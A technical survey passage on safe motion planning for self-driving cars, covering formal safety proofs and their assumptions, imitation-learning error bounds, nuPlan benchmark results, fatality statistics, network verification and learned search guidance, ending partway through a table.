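Pek and Althoff use almost the same formula for following distance as RSS, except that their car holds its speed during the response time. They criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, which real drivers may not follow, and for lacking a formal specification that a car could use to check its trajectories. The first criticism also applies partly to their own proof, which assumes that others drive legally.

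### What the proofs assume

The induction holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits on their motion. In the RSS example, the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the rear car has 75 m left. Even if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.5 s, it hits the wreck at about 72 km/h. Pek and Althoff argue that if a vehicle ahead crashes into a traffic jam, the car behind would not be accountable because the other driver broke the traffic rules.

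Magdici and colleagues also assume that drivers behind the car will avoid hitting it, as they are supposed to, so they leave those vehicles out. If the fallback brakes hard, a tailgater can therefore still hit the car from behind.

The safety proof also depends on correct perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they enter the field of view. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the system computes no reachable set for that cyclist and may verify a plan that would hit them. Errors in measured position or speed do less harm if they stay within known bounds, because the initial set can include them.

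The car must also be able to follow the plan closely. The system can allow for small deviations by enlarging the obstacles or computing a reachable set for its own car, but it can't allow for ice it doesn't know about. If the road permits braking at only 2 m/s² instead of the expected 7 m/s², the fallback needs 3.5 times the distance to stop. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) calls an accurate model of the vehicle a fundamental assumption behind such notions of safety.

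Finally, the checking software has to be correct and the hardware has to keep working. Some faults are harmless. When the solver failed on the Munich drive, for example, the system would only have braked unnecessarily. But an error that made the system accept an unsafe plan would invalidate the proof. Pek and Althoff's 2018 paper does not cover software errors and assumes redundant hardware.

### Does the car brake for things that never happen?

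A system that allows for everything others might do can become too cautious to be useful. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that the set of possible inevitable collision states among many people or robots is so large that a robot has to stop and wait too often. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) describes a similar problem on the road. When a car is about to overtake, another driver might legally change into its lane. A reachability-based planner has to allow for this, so it abandons the manoeuvre and brakes, even if the other driver stays in lane.

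Verifying only the first part of the plan helps because the car can then start to overtake as long as it has a way to abort. But it still brakes if a lane change early in the manoeuvre would leave it no way to abort.

Adding traffic rules to the prediction also makes the system less cautious. A third of the interventions on the Munich drive happened because the prediction didn't include the rule that oncoming drivers had to give way. Each added rule shrinks the predicted sets, so the system can prove more plans safe, but the proof doesn't cover drivers who break the rule.

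A planner can also accept a small probability of collision. Althoff and colleagues estimate that probability for each state instead of excluding every state from which a collision might be unavoidable. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* uses probabilistic limits and replans frequently to keep uncertainty about the next few moments low. Both let the car move more freely, but they give up the guarantee that no permitted behaviour can cause a crash.

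More recent work aims to make planners less cautious by having them plan for several outcomes at once. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish reactive planners, which switch to a fallback after detecting a problem, from proactive planners, which plan a shared first part followed by a separate continuation for each possible outcome. At a junction where an oncoming car may turn across the vehicle's path, a proactive planner can choose an approach speed that suits both continuing and stopping, and postpone the decision until the other driver's intention is clear. A reactive planner approaches as if the car will not turn, and may have to brake hard if it does.

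### When other drivers break the rules

Real drivers speed, run red lights and cut in too closely. Pek and colleagues drop an assumption for any driver who violates it. If a driver crosses into an oncoming lane, for example, their system stops assuming that this driver will keep to the permitted lanes, and enlarges the area it predicts the driver could reach. But by then the car may already be in a state that was safe only under the old assumption, and the larger area may overlap with the car's fallback.

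*Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* divides a plan into sections that are guaranteed safe for all time and passageways in which a broken assumption could expose the car to a collision. When overtaking, for example, a car may reach a point of no return before it reaches a point from which it is certain to arrive safely. The method shortens such passageways before the car sets off, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

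Another reply is to claim less. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) guarantees *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. In tests on critical city scenes recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. RSS is also meant to ensure that a car doesn't cause an accident, though the car may still be involved in one (*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2020).

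Legal safety is useful for certification and liability, since an investigator can check which assumption failed. It is less useful for predicting how many people will be hurt, because a car that always had the right of way could satisfy it and still crash often in a city where many drivers ignore red lights.

### Road users the car can't see

Other road users can be hidden even when they obey every rule. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* recounts from official reports that in October 2023, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco collided with a car hidden by a city bus. In February 2024, another Waymo car in the city struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV waiting in the next lane hid a turning vehicle from a third Waymo car. The injuries were minor, and the reports don't assign blame.

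A checker can handle hidden road users by assuming they exist. Pek and Althoff's 2018 method places a stationary obstacle at the edge of the visible area, so the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see. At a junction, a hidden vehicle may also be moving, so the system must compute a reachable set for everything that could be hidden. It can shrink this set over time. If the car has been able to see one end of a hidden stretch of road and nothing has entered, the system can rule out any vehicle that would have had to enter there.

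The guarantee may also have to be weaker. According to *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, a robot that sees only part of an unknown, changing environment can't in general rule out all collisions. The paper instead proposes *passive safety*, which guarantees that the robot will already be at rest if a collision happens. A car with this guarantee would not drive into a cyclist, but a cyclist could still ride into the stopped car.

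*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* shows that a car can avoid emergency braking if its planner considers hidden vehicles early enough. In a one-lane simulation, a car with a target speed of 15 m/s approached a crest, where its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. With braking of at most 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, it could stop within 15 m only if it was travelling at about 11 m/s or less. The simulation compared three versions of the planner. The first ignored hidden vehicles and couldn't stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. The second had a separate safety check, which forced an emergency stop after about 2 s whether or not the road was blocked. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again. The third took the check into account while planning, so it slowed down early and needed no emergency braking.

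The third planner searches a tree, but its computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon. At each of five levels, it tries 128 actions for every plan it has kept, sorts the results into 32 groups by speed, and keeps only the best-scoring plan in each group. It therefore generates at most about 16,500 plan segments, whereas the full tree would have 34 billion branches at the last level alone. The search is incomplete because it may discard the best plan, or even the only one that makes progress. It is still sound, since every plan it keeps has a verified fallback.

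In the simulation, the vehicle perceived everything in view perfectly. To allow for imperfect perception, *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* suggests also treating a margin of the visible area as hidden. The guarantee would then hold only if the margin was large enough to contain everything the sensors had missed.

Such margins work for hazards designers have foreseen, such as a late detection at the edge of the view. Zheng and colleagues found that developers typically use formal guarantees for physical hazards, but still rely mostly on tests for objects and situations unlike anything in the planner's design or training data.

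## How safe are learned planners without a proof?

In simulation, the best learned planners now score higher than the rule-based planner that led in 2023, but they still cause collisions. Average scores are also weak evidence about rare accidents. Better evidence requires very long test drives or mathematical methods that so far cover only small networks, short periods or moderate probabilities.

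### How small errors add up

A planner that imitates people learns from recordings of good driving. If it steers the car 30 cm to the right of where a human would have driven, few recordings show a car in that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further. Replanning doesn't stop the drift, because each new plan comes from the same network in a less familiar situation.

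In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to copy a person's steering in a racing game, where the kart could fall off a track floating in space. Training on more of that person's laps did not make the kart fall off less often. The laps were nearly all alike, so they never showed how to recover from a mistake.

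The damage has a mathematical limit. Let ε be the probability that the planner departs from the expert's action at a time step, measured in situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of time steps in the whole drive, which can be far more than the planning horizon H. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, and in the worst case the car never recovers, so every step from then on costs 1. A first mistake at step 1 costs T, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

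ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of εT². Ross and Bagnell published the bound in an earlier paper, and for some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a planner on the expert's drives.
2. Let this planner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
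3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to the data, train again and return to step 2.

Now ε describes errors in the situations that the planner's own driving leads to, including the difficult ones. If a mistake adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the drive when the expert takes over afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uεT. When recovery is quick, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only linearly with T.

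Take a planner that makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions and decides ten times a second:

| Length of drive | Steps (T) | Trained on the expert's situations | Trained on its own situations, u = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 600 | up to 18 bad steps | up to 0.06 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | up to 1,800 bad steps | up to 0.6 |

If the car needs a second to get back on course, u is 10 and the values in the last column become 0.6 and 6. If the car cannot recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T. The same ε is also harder to reach in the planner's own situations because they are more varied.

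In the racing game, the kart never fell off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger with one lap each. With another method, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With a real car, step 2 would mean letting an unfinished planner make mistakes in traffic, so developers mostly run this step in simulation.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that whether imitation from recordings alone is fundamentally worse than interactive methods such as DAgger depends on how the planner is trained and how its error is measured. For years, researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that it was. The paper analyses training with the *logarithmic loss*, which is lower when the network gives the expert's actions a higher probability. Language models are usually trained with the same loss.

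Their proof looks at whole drives instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the planner and the expert are in identical situations, so the chance that a drive contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. If this chance is p, the extra cost is at most p times the highest possible cost of a drive. For n recorded drives, the resulting bound is

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

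with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the highest possible cost of a drive and |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and the bound is linear. A drive ten times as long then requires ten times as many recordings for the same extra cost, instead of a hundred times as many. If a drive costs at most 1 in total, for example because only the first crash counts, the bound doesn't depend on T at all.

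The linear bound depends on three conditions. First, the same network must make the decisions at every step, as it does in most learned planners. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns. Second, the network must be able to represent the expert's policy. Third, the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². Human drivers' choices vary, and they react to things that a planner's inputs may leave out, so the linear bound may not apply to planners trained on their driving.

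Steering raises a further difficulty because it is continuous. A planner can choose to brake exactly when the expert does, but it will never match the expert's steering angle exactly, so by Foster's measure it disagrees with the expert at every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when actions are continuous, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the vehicle is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. For example, a 1 cm error that grew by 5% per step would reach 1.3 m after 100 steps, or 10 s.

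Their proof covers planners that are smooth and deterministic, or that add the same random noise in every situation. It does not cover diffusion planners or planners that carry out several actions before observing the scene again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies carrying out several actions in this way as a remedy, along with more varied data. A car that replans ten times a second probably gains less from carrying out several actions between observations. Choosing from a finite list of actions can also help. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that rounding actions to such a list adds an error that grows only polynomially if the vehicle is stable and the policy is smooth in a certain sense.

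### Testing a planner on its own mistakes

An *open-loop test* compares the planner's output with what the human driver did next, and the planner's errors never affect its later inputs. In a *closed-loop test*, the simulated car follows the planner's output, so errors do affect later inputs. The nuPlan benchmark offers both. Its closed-loop tests use 15 s scenes and come in two versions. In the *non-reactive* version, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if they drive into the simulated car. In the *reactive* version, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

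The two kinds of test can rank planners in opposite orders, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Their small network, PDM-Open, predicted the human driver's path better than any other planner tested, scoring 86 out of 100, but scored 50 and 54 in the two closed-loop tests. In one scene, it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually left the road. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 38 for prediction but 76 and 77 in closed loop, where the best learned planner scored 73 and 72.

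In 2023, Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed, the rule-based core of the planner that won the first nuPlan challenge. It never changes lanes, and its 15 candidate plans combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane (the centre and 1 m to either side). It simulates each candidate for 4 s, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity. If even the best plan leads to a collision within 2 s, the car makes an emergency stop. PDM-Closed scored 93 and 92 and took 91 ms to produce a plan.

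### How the order changed

In September 2026, *DriveZero* reported higher scores for DriveRL than for PDM-Closed in all six of the usual closed-loop tests. The table gives the paper's results without the optional search that DriveRL can run while driving. Diffusion Planner learned by imitation.

| Scenes | Traffic | Replayed human drive | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner | DriveRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
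| Val14 (1,118) | non-reactive | 93.53 | 92.84 | 89.87 | 95.16 |
| Val14 (1,118) | reactive | 80.32 | 92.12 | 82.80 | 94.25 |
| Test14-hard (272) | non-reactive | 85.96 | 65.08 | 75.99 | 89.97 |
| Test14-hard (272) | reactive | 68.80 | 75.19 | 69.22 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random (261) | non-reactive | 94.03 | 90.05 | 89.19 | 94.50 |
| Test14-random (261) | reactive | 75.86 | 91.63 | 82.93 | 95.00 |

DriveRL leads PDM-Closed by only about 2 points on Val14 but by 25 and 14 on the hard scenes. The gaps on the hard scenes are larger partly because Cheng and colleagues, who assembled that set in 2023, ran PDM-Closed on a larger collection and kept the scenes of each type in which it did worst. The Val14 comparison is therefore fairer. DriveRL's lead over the human recording also means less than it seems, especially in reactive traffic, because the recorded trajectory stays the same when the other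 cars behave differently.

DriveRL uses recorded human driving only to set up training scenes and goals; the policy doesn't copy it. Training ran 196,608 simulated scenes at once on 96 graphics processors, for up to 22 s each. The 2,400 rounds took 21 hours and covered about 330 years of driving. The policy loses 1 point for a collision and about 2 for leaving the road, and either ends the run. It gains half a point for reaching a goal. Six ratings, including comfort and time to collision, are multiplied together, so a good rating can't make up for a terrible one. Simulated vehicles ahead sometimes brake at up to 10 m/s², which rarely happens in the recordings. Like DAgger, this training covers situations that the policy's own mistakes create, but it uses a reward instead of an expert.

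Other planners trained without human examples also score well. The one in *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which learned by driving among copies of itself, scored 94.19 on Val14, compared with 92.28 for the best earlier imitation planner. Imitation planners have improved less. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that its diffusion planner averaged 85.62 over the six tests, barely above PDM-Closed at 84.49 and well below DriveRL at 93.01.

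Most imitation planners also score lower when traffic reacts to them. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that they learn to infer the right action from other cars' recorded movements, which stops working once those cars respond to the planner. The score of the paper's own small network, trained in closed loop, dropped less.

### Why a score of 95 is not a guarantee

nuPlan scores each scene as a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average. An at-fault collision sets the penalty factor to 0 or 0.5, and leaving the drivable area sets it to 0. The average covers time to collision and progress (weight 5 each), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

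Suppose planner A drives 97 of 100 scenes perfectly and crashes in the other three, which gives it a score of 97. Planner B never crashes and is otherwise perfect, but makes only 80% of the expected progress. It scores lower than planner A, at (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or 93.75 out of 100.

Real planners show the same trade-off. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) improved its collision rating on reactive Val14 from 92.98 to 94.01, but its total score fell from 82.70 to 81.37 because it made less progress. In a separate training run of DriveRL, adding a reward for obeying traffic lights cut the share of scenes with red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores, which don't count those violations, fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

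DriveRL's collision rating on the hard reactive scenes was 97.43. Each scene counts as 0, 0.5 or 1, so DriveRL must have caused a collision in 7 to 14 of the 272 scenes, which total 68 minutes of driving. Some of these collisions may be artefacts. Dauner and colleagues point out that objects can suddenly appear in front of the car if it gets ahead of where the human driver was.

Developers also design planners around the score. PDM-Closed chooses its plan with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring formula. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes classical planners whose cost weights and safety margins come from a random search for the best nuPlan score on 84 training scenes. DriveRL trains largely among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controls the traffic in the reactive test. *When the Score Becomes the Target*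 (2026) examines the planner Plan-R1, whose non-reactive score rose from 85.5 to 88.9 with reinforcement learning. The planner's progress improved, but its sharpest jolts got worse.

The test conditions are also easier than real driving. nuPlan gives planners the true positions of all nearby road users, and Karnchanachari and colleagues left out night driving and heavy rain. When they trained a planner only on Las Vegas, its reactive score was 0.57 (out of 1) there, 0.50 in Boston and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Newer planners have this problem too. On another simulator, the *TerraTransfer++* planner scored 0.71 on scenes from one dataset and 0.36 on scenes from another.

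### How many miles without a death?

If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

The US road safety agency NHTSA estimated 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024 and 1.06 in the first half of 2025. To show that its planner is at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death at the 2024 rate, or 283 million at the 2025 rate. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need five to six years. A single death would raise the requirement at the 2024 rate to 395 million miles.

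A good planner can easily fail this test. A planner exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a planner twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. After each software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

Minor crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so analysts can estimate their rate sooner, and they use it to judge the fleets already on public roads. But a low rate of minor crashes implies a low death rate only if the planner's crashes are no more severe than those of human drivers.

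The same formula shows that a benchmark can prove little about safety. If a planner had no at-fault collisions in the 1,118 Val14 scenes, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it causes collisions in fewer than 0.27% of such scenes, which could still mean one every 93 minutes of driving.

### Proofs about the network itself

Neural network verification can cover infinitely many situations at once. The user specifies a set of inputs and a condition, for example that the planner brakes at 4 m/s² or more whenever the gap is 10 to 12 m and the closing speed is 5 to 6 m/s. The verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

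Many networks consist of neurons that are either on, passing on a positive value, or off, replacing a negative value with zero. When the on and off neurons are known, the network is a linear function. The verifier calculates the range of values each neuron can take, and if a neuron could be either on or off, it may have to examine both cases. With 100 such neurons there are up to 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, so exhaustive checking again grows exponentially, this time with the size of the network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, but they also verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. By 2025, tools such as α,β-CROWN could verify some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, typically against tiny changes to a single image.

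These proofs cover one decision. To prove that a car won't crash, the verifier has to alternate between the network and a model of the car's motion, and each step starts from the approximate result of the last. If every step makes the set of possible states 5% too large, the set is 11 times too large after 50 steps and 214 times too large after 110. One standard problem for such proofs, from the annual verification-tool competition ARCH-COMP, has a cruise-control network with 100 hidden neurons, 50 decisions over 5 s and one car ahead that brakes in a known way. DriveRL, which comes without such a proof, has 5.7 million parameters, takes in up to 95 other road users and trains on runs of 110 decisions.

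### Margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's past errors. Suppose a planner relies on a network that predicts where other road users will be. The developer tests the network on 999 recorded scenes not used in training and notes the largest position error in each, over all time steps and road users. To get a margin that covers this error in 95% of scenes, the developer takes the 950th smallest of the 999 errors. If that error is 1.8 m, the planner stays at least 1.8 m away from every predicted position.

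The proof assumes that a new scene comes from the same source as the recorded ones. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors, so the chance that it is no larger than the 950th smallest recorded error is at least 95%. The guarantee covers the whole prediction, however many steps it has, but longer predictions usually have larger errors and so need a wider margin. Developers can also calculate a separate margin for each step, but they then have to divide the permitted 5% among the steps. For 50 steps, this leaves 0.1% each and requires at least 999 recorded scenes.

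The 95% is an average over all scenes. If a tenth of them are at junctions, the margin could hold in only 70% of those and in 98% of the rest. The guarantee also no longer holds if new scenes differ systematically from the recorded ones. This can happen as soon as the planner uses the margin, because the car then drives differently and other drivers respond. Adaptive versions widen the margin after each miss, but they control only the long-run rate of misses.

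Guaranteeing a failure rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 recorded scenes, which is 19 for 5% and 999,999 for one in a million. Not every failure leads to a crash, let alone a fatal one, but a guarantee as strict as the human driving record of about one death per 80 million miles would need roughly as much data as the test drives.

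## How can learning make search fast enough to drive with?

Learning can shrink a search tree in two ways. A learned policy narrows the tree by indicating which actions are worth trying. A learned value function shortens it by estimating how well things will go from a given state onward, so the search can stop there. The planner then examines far fewer states, but every network call takes time, and in a car these calls can take more time than the smaller tree saves. TreeIRL, a planner that has driven on public roads in Las Vegas, meets its deadline by running its networks only before and after the search.

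### A narrower and shorter tree

In the earlier example with five actions and one other driver, the full tree for a 4 s plan of eight steps has about 2.6 billion paths. LeTS-Drive, a planner Cai and Hsu developed for dense, unregulated city traffic, shrinks such a tree in three ways.

It first samples K *scenarios*, each consisting of a starting state drawn from the planner's belief and a list of random numbers that fixes in advance how every uncertain event turns out. Within a scenario each action has a single outcome, so the tree branches only on the planner's actions. This reduces the size of the tree from |A|^H |Z|^H to |A|^H K, where |A| is again the number of actions and |Z| is the number of possible observations.

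The value network then lets the search stop after D steps instead of H, which reduces the computation to |A|^D K. Finally, the policy network steers the search towards a few of the actions, so the effective branching factor falls below |A|. The times in the table are based on 500 scenarios, a value estimate after four steps, a policy that narrows the search to two actions per step, and one microsecond per path. They exclude the time needed to run the networks.

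| Search | Paths | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full tree | 15^8 = 2.6 billion | 43 min |
| 500 scenarios | 5^8 × 500 = 195 million | 3.3 min |
| Value estimate after 4 steps | 5^4 × 500 = 312,500 | 0.3 s |
| Two actions instead of five | 2^4 × 500 = 8,000 | 8 ms |

A second driver with three options would raise the first of these times to more than six months and leave the others unchanged. But a sample can miss rare events. If another driver runs a red light in one in 1,000 possible futures, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 scenarios includes this event.

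The search still takes exponentially longer as D grows, but a longer horizon H no longer requires a deeper tree, provided the value network is accurate, because the network has learned during training to estimate the value of what happens beyond D.

### How the networks guide the search

LeTS-Drive extends HyP-DESPOT, a search method that uses no learning. HyP-DESPOT keeps an upper bound u and a lower bound on the value of each belief in the search tree. It repeatedly follows the most promising path down the tree, extends it by one step and updates the bounds on the way back up. It can stop at any time and return the best action found so far.

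In LeTS-Drive, the search continues from a belief β with the action a that has the highest value of

u(β, a) + c · π(a) · √( N(β) / (N(β, a) + 1) ).

Here π(a) is the policy network's probability for action a, N(β) is the number of earlier visits to this belief, N(β, a) is the number of those visits that continued with a, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives braking a probability of 60% and accelerating 5%. After 16 visits, with braking chosen in eight and accelerating in none, the second term is 0.8 for braking and 0.2 for accelerating. After 400 visits, with braking chosen in 390 and accelerating still in none, it is 0.6 for braking and 1.0 for accelerating. A low probability from the network therefore delays an action but does not exclude it.

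The value network estimates the value at the end of each path. LeTS-Drive clips this estimate to between a lower bound from simulated drives and an upper bound from a simple formula. If the bounds are −50 and −10 and the network returns 5, the search uses −10. When Cai and Hsu switched the clipping off, the planner became too optimistic. It seldom slowed down during training and had more near-misses.

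### Search and learning in a loop

The two networks start with random parameters and learn from the search that uses them:

1. The planner drives in a simulator and searches with the current networks.
2. For each decision, it records the situation, the action that the search chose and the value that the search computed.
3. The learner adjusts the policy network towards the chosen actions and the value network towards the computed values.
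4. After every few adjustments, the planner receives the new networks.

A search usually finds a somewhat better action than the policy network alone would, because it looks ahead. Imitating the search improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. In a variant of LeTS-Drive, the policy network learns from rewards in the simulator instead of from the actions the search chose, so it depends less on the planner's model of traffic.

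Cai and Hsu trained the planner in a simulation of Meskel Square, a junction in Addis Ababa, with 110 trucks, buses, cars, motorcycles and pedestrians. The car's top speed was 6 m/s, and the planner had 0.3 s for each decision, three times the usual limit. Training took about 20 hours and 300,000 decisions. The table covers more than 1,000 test drives at the same junction with new random traffic. A near-miss is a time step with less than 0.33 s to a collision, and the last column is calculated from the other two at three steps per second.

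| Planner | Near-misses per 1,000 steps | Average speed | Near-misses per km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyP-DESPOT, no networks | 10.0 | 3.53 m/s | 8.5 |
| Networks trained once on HyP-DESPOT | 8.5 | 3.16 m/s | 8.1 |
| Loop, learning from the search | 5.7 | 2.74 m/s | 6.2 |
| Loop, learning from rewards | 6.6 | 3.00 m/s | 6.6 |

The loop reduced near-misses per time step by up to 43%, partly because the car drove more slowly. Per kilometre, the reduction was at most 27%. Repeating the loop mattered more than adding networks once, since networks trained on a fixed set of HyP-DESPOT's decisions barely changed the rate per kilometre. LeTS-Drive searched smaller and shallower trees than HyP-DESPOT in the same 0.3 s, but its advantage grew as Cai and Hsu raised the number of road users from 44 to 110.

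Without further training, the planner did almost as well at a junction in Shanghai and on a motorway in Singapore as a version trained there. All of these tests favour the planner because the simulator moves traffic with GAMMA, the same motion model the planner uses to predict attentive drivers. Real drivers would match its predictions less closely.

### A theorem for unlimited time

Cai and Hsu also proved that LeTS-Drive is near-optimal under certain conditions. If the planning time is unlimited, the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the top of the tree closes after a finite number of steps. With a probability of at least 1 − τ, for any chosen τ between 0 and 1, the resulting policy π̂ then satisfies

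V(π̂) ≥ V(π*) − ε(K),

where V is the expected total reward, π* is the best possible policy and ε(K) is an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many scenarios.

LeTS-Drive provably ends up with the same policy as HyP-DESPOT, however bad its networks are, because it has two safeguards. First, at regular intervals, the planner follows the path with the highest upper bound, as HyP-DESPOT does, without using the policy network. Second, the planner clips the learned values to keep them between the lower and upper bounds, so when the bounds meet, the learned value must equal them.

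The theorem therefore does not show that the networks help, since it would also hold if they returned random numbers. It also doesn't cover a search that stops after 0.3 s. The claim that the computation falls to |A|^D K depends on accurate value estimates, and the evidence for their accuracy is the simulator tests. A near-optimal expected reward does not rule out collisions either, because LeTS-Drive gives a collision a large penalty but weighs it against the other penalties.

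### Learned estimates for A*

Learning can supply the heuristic for A*, which estimates the remaining cost. The planner that Ajanović and colleagues tested on a street in Sarajevo used a heuristic that ignored traffic, so the size of the search varied widely depending on whether other vehicles were in the way. *Safe learning-based optimal motion planning for automated driving* (Ajanović, Lacević and colleagues, 2018) proposed computing the heuristic with a neural network that takes traffic into account. The network's input is a three-dimensional grid of lane, distance and time, in which other vehicles and red lights occupy cells. The grid stays the same size regardless of the number of vehicles.

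The training data would come from searches that continue after finding a plan until they have explored every reachable state. States from which the search can reach the end of the horizon get their exact remaining cost. States from which every continuation collides get an infinite cost, so the network would learn to recognise something close to inevitable collision states.

A network can overestimate the remaining cost, which breaks the proof that A* finds the cheapest plan. The remedy is to clip the network's estimate h_ML with the older, admissible heuristic h_DP:

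h_DP ≤ h_ML ≤ ε · h_DP, with ε ≥ 1.

The plan then costs at most ε times the optimum. Suppose the best plan costs 90 and ε is 1.5. Until A* finishes, some state on the best plan is on its list, and the estimated total cost of that state is at most 1.5 × 90 = 135. A* would take this state before any goal with a cost above 135. (As with other inconsistent heuristics, the planner must be willing to revisit a state if it finds a cheaper way there.)

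Clipping also limits how much the network can help. If a traffic jam triples the remaining cost and ε is 1.5, the clipped estimate can be at most half the true cost. With a larger ε, the network could steer the search away from the jam sooner, but the guarantee would be weaker.

The 2018 proposal did not include a trained network. Ajanović, Beglerović and Lacević (2019) tested the idea in *A novel approach to model exploration for value function learning*, using grid mazes in which obstacles covered a third of the cells. They searched backwards from the goal and continued past the first solution, which gave them 122,449 training examples from 531 mazes, compared with 12,007 from the solution paths alone. They also penalised overestimates more heavily than underestimates during training. In 100 new mazes, the learned heuristic expanded fewer states than the usual distance estimate. The paths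 were hardly longer even with ε at 3.5, so the actual loss in path quality was much smaller than the guarantee allowed, at least in mazes without moving obstacles.

A better hand-built heuristic can also save work while keeping the proof of optimality. On a 1 km stretch of motorway near Graz, *A novel model-based heuristic for energy optimal motion planning for automated driving* (2017) nearly halved the number of states and still found the same speed profile as dynamic programming. Some planners give up optimality even though they use no learning. *Search-Based Motion Planning for Performance Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds terms to a racing planner's heuristic that favour smooth driving and keep the car away from the edge of the track.

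Tesla gave a more dramatic example at its AI Day on 19 August 2021, a presentation that Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving* described as "long on technical details". Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team, showed a car that had to reach a parking space past kerbs, cones and parked cars:

| Search | Nodes |
| --- | --- |
| A* with the straight-line distance to the goal | 400,000 |
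| A* with a navigation route added | 22,000 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network | 288 |

The straight-line heuristic led the search into dead ends that it had to back out of. The network had the whole scene as input, so it could guide the search around the obstacles from the start.

The roughly 1,400-fold reduction comes from one demonstration that Tesla called a toy problem, and the two searches differ in method as well as guidance. The reduction is also in nodes searched, not time. If A* took one microsecond per node, its 400,000 nodes would take 0.4 s, and the guided search would be faster only if its 288 nodes averaged less than 1.4 ms each, including the time to run the network. Elluswamy presented these networks as work in progress.

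### When a network call costs more than it saves

*Monte Carlo tree search* grows a tree of action sequences selectively, by repeated simulation of promising branches. Each iteration has four steps:

1. *Selection*: starting from the current state, follow actions that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. *Expansion*: on reaching a new state, add it to the tree.
3. *Evaluation*: estimate the value of the new state, either with a value network or by simulating the rest of the drive under a simple policy.
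4. *Backup*: update the average value and the number of visits for every action on the path.

In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*, Peridis, Troullinos and colleagues (2026) measured how many search iterations a policy network saves. They simulated an hour of traffic on a 500 m stretch of motorway without lanes, where every vehicle used the same planner to choose among 15 possible accelerations. The table gives the average number of collisions at a traffic flow of 5,400 vehicles an hour.

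| Iterations | Search alone | Search with network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 90.0 | 113.8 |
| 50 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
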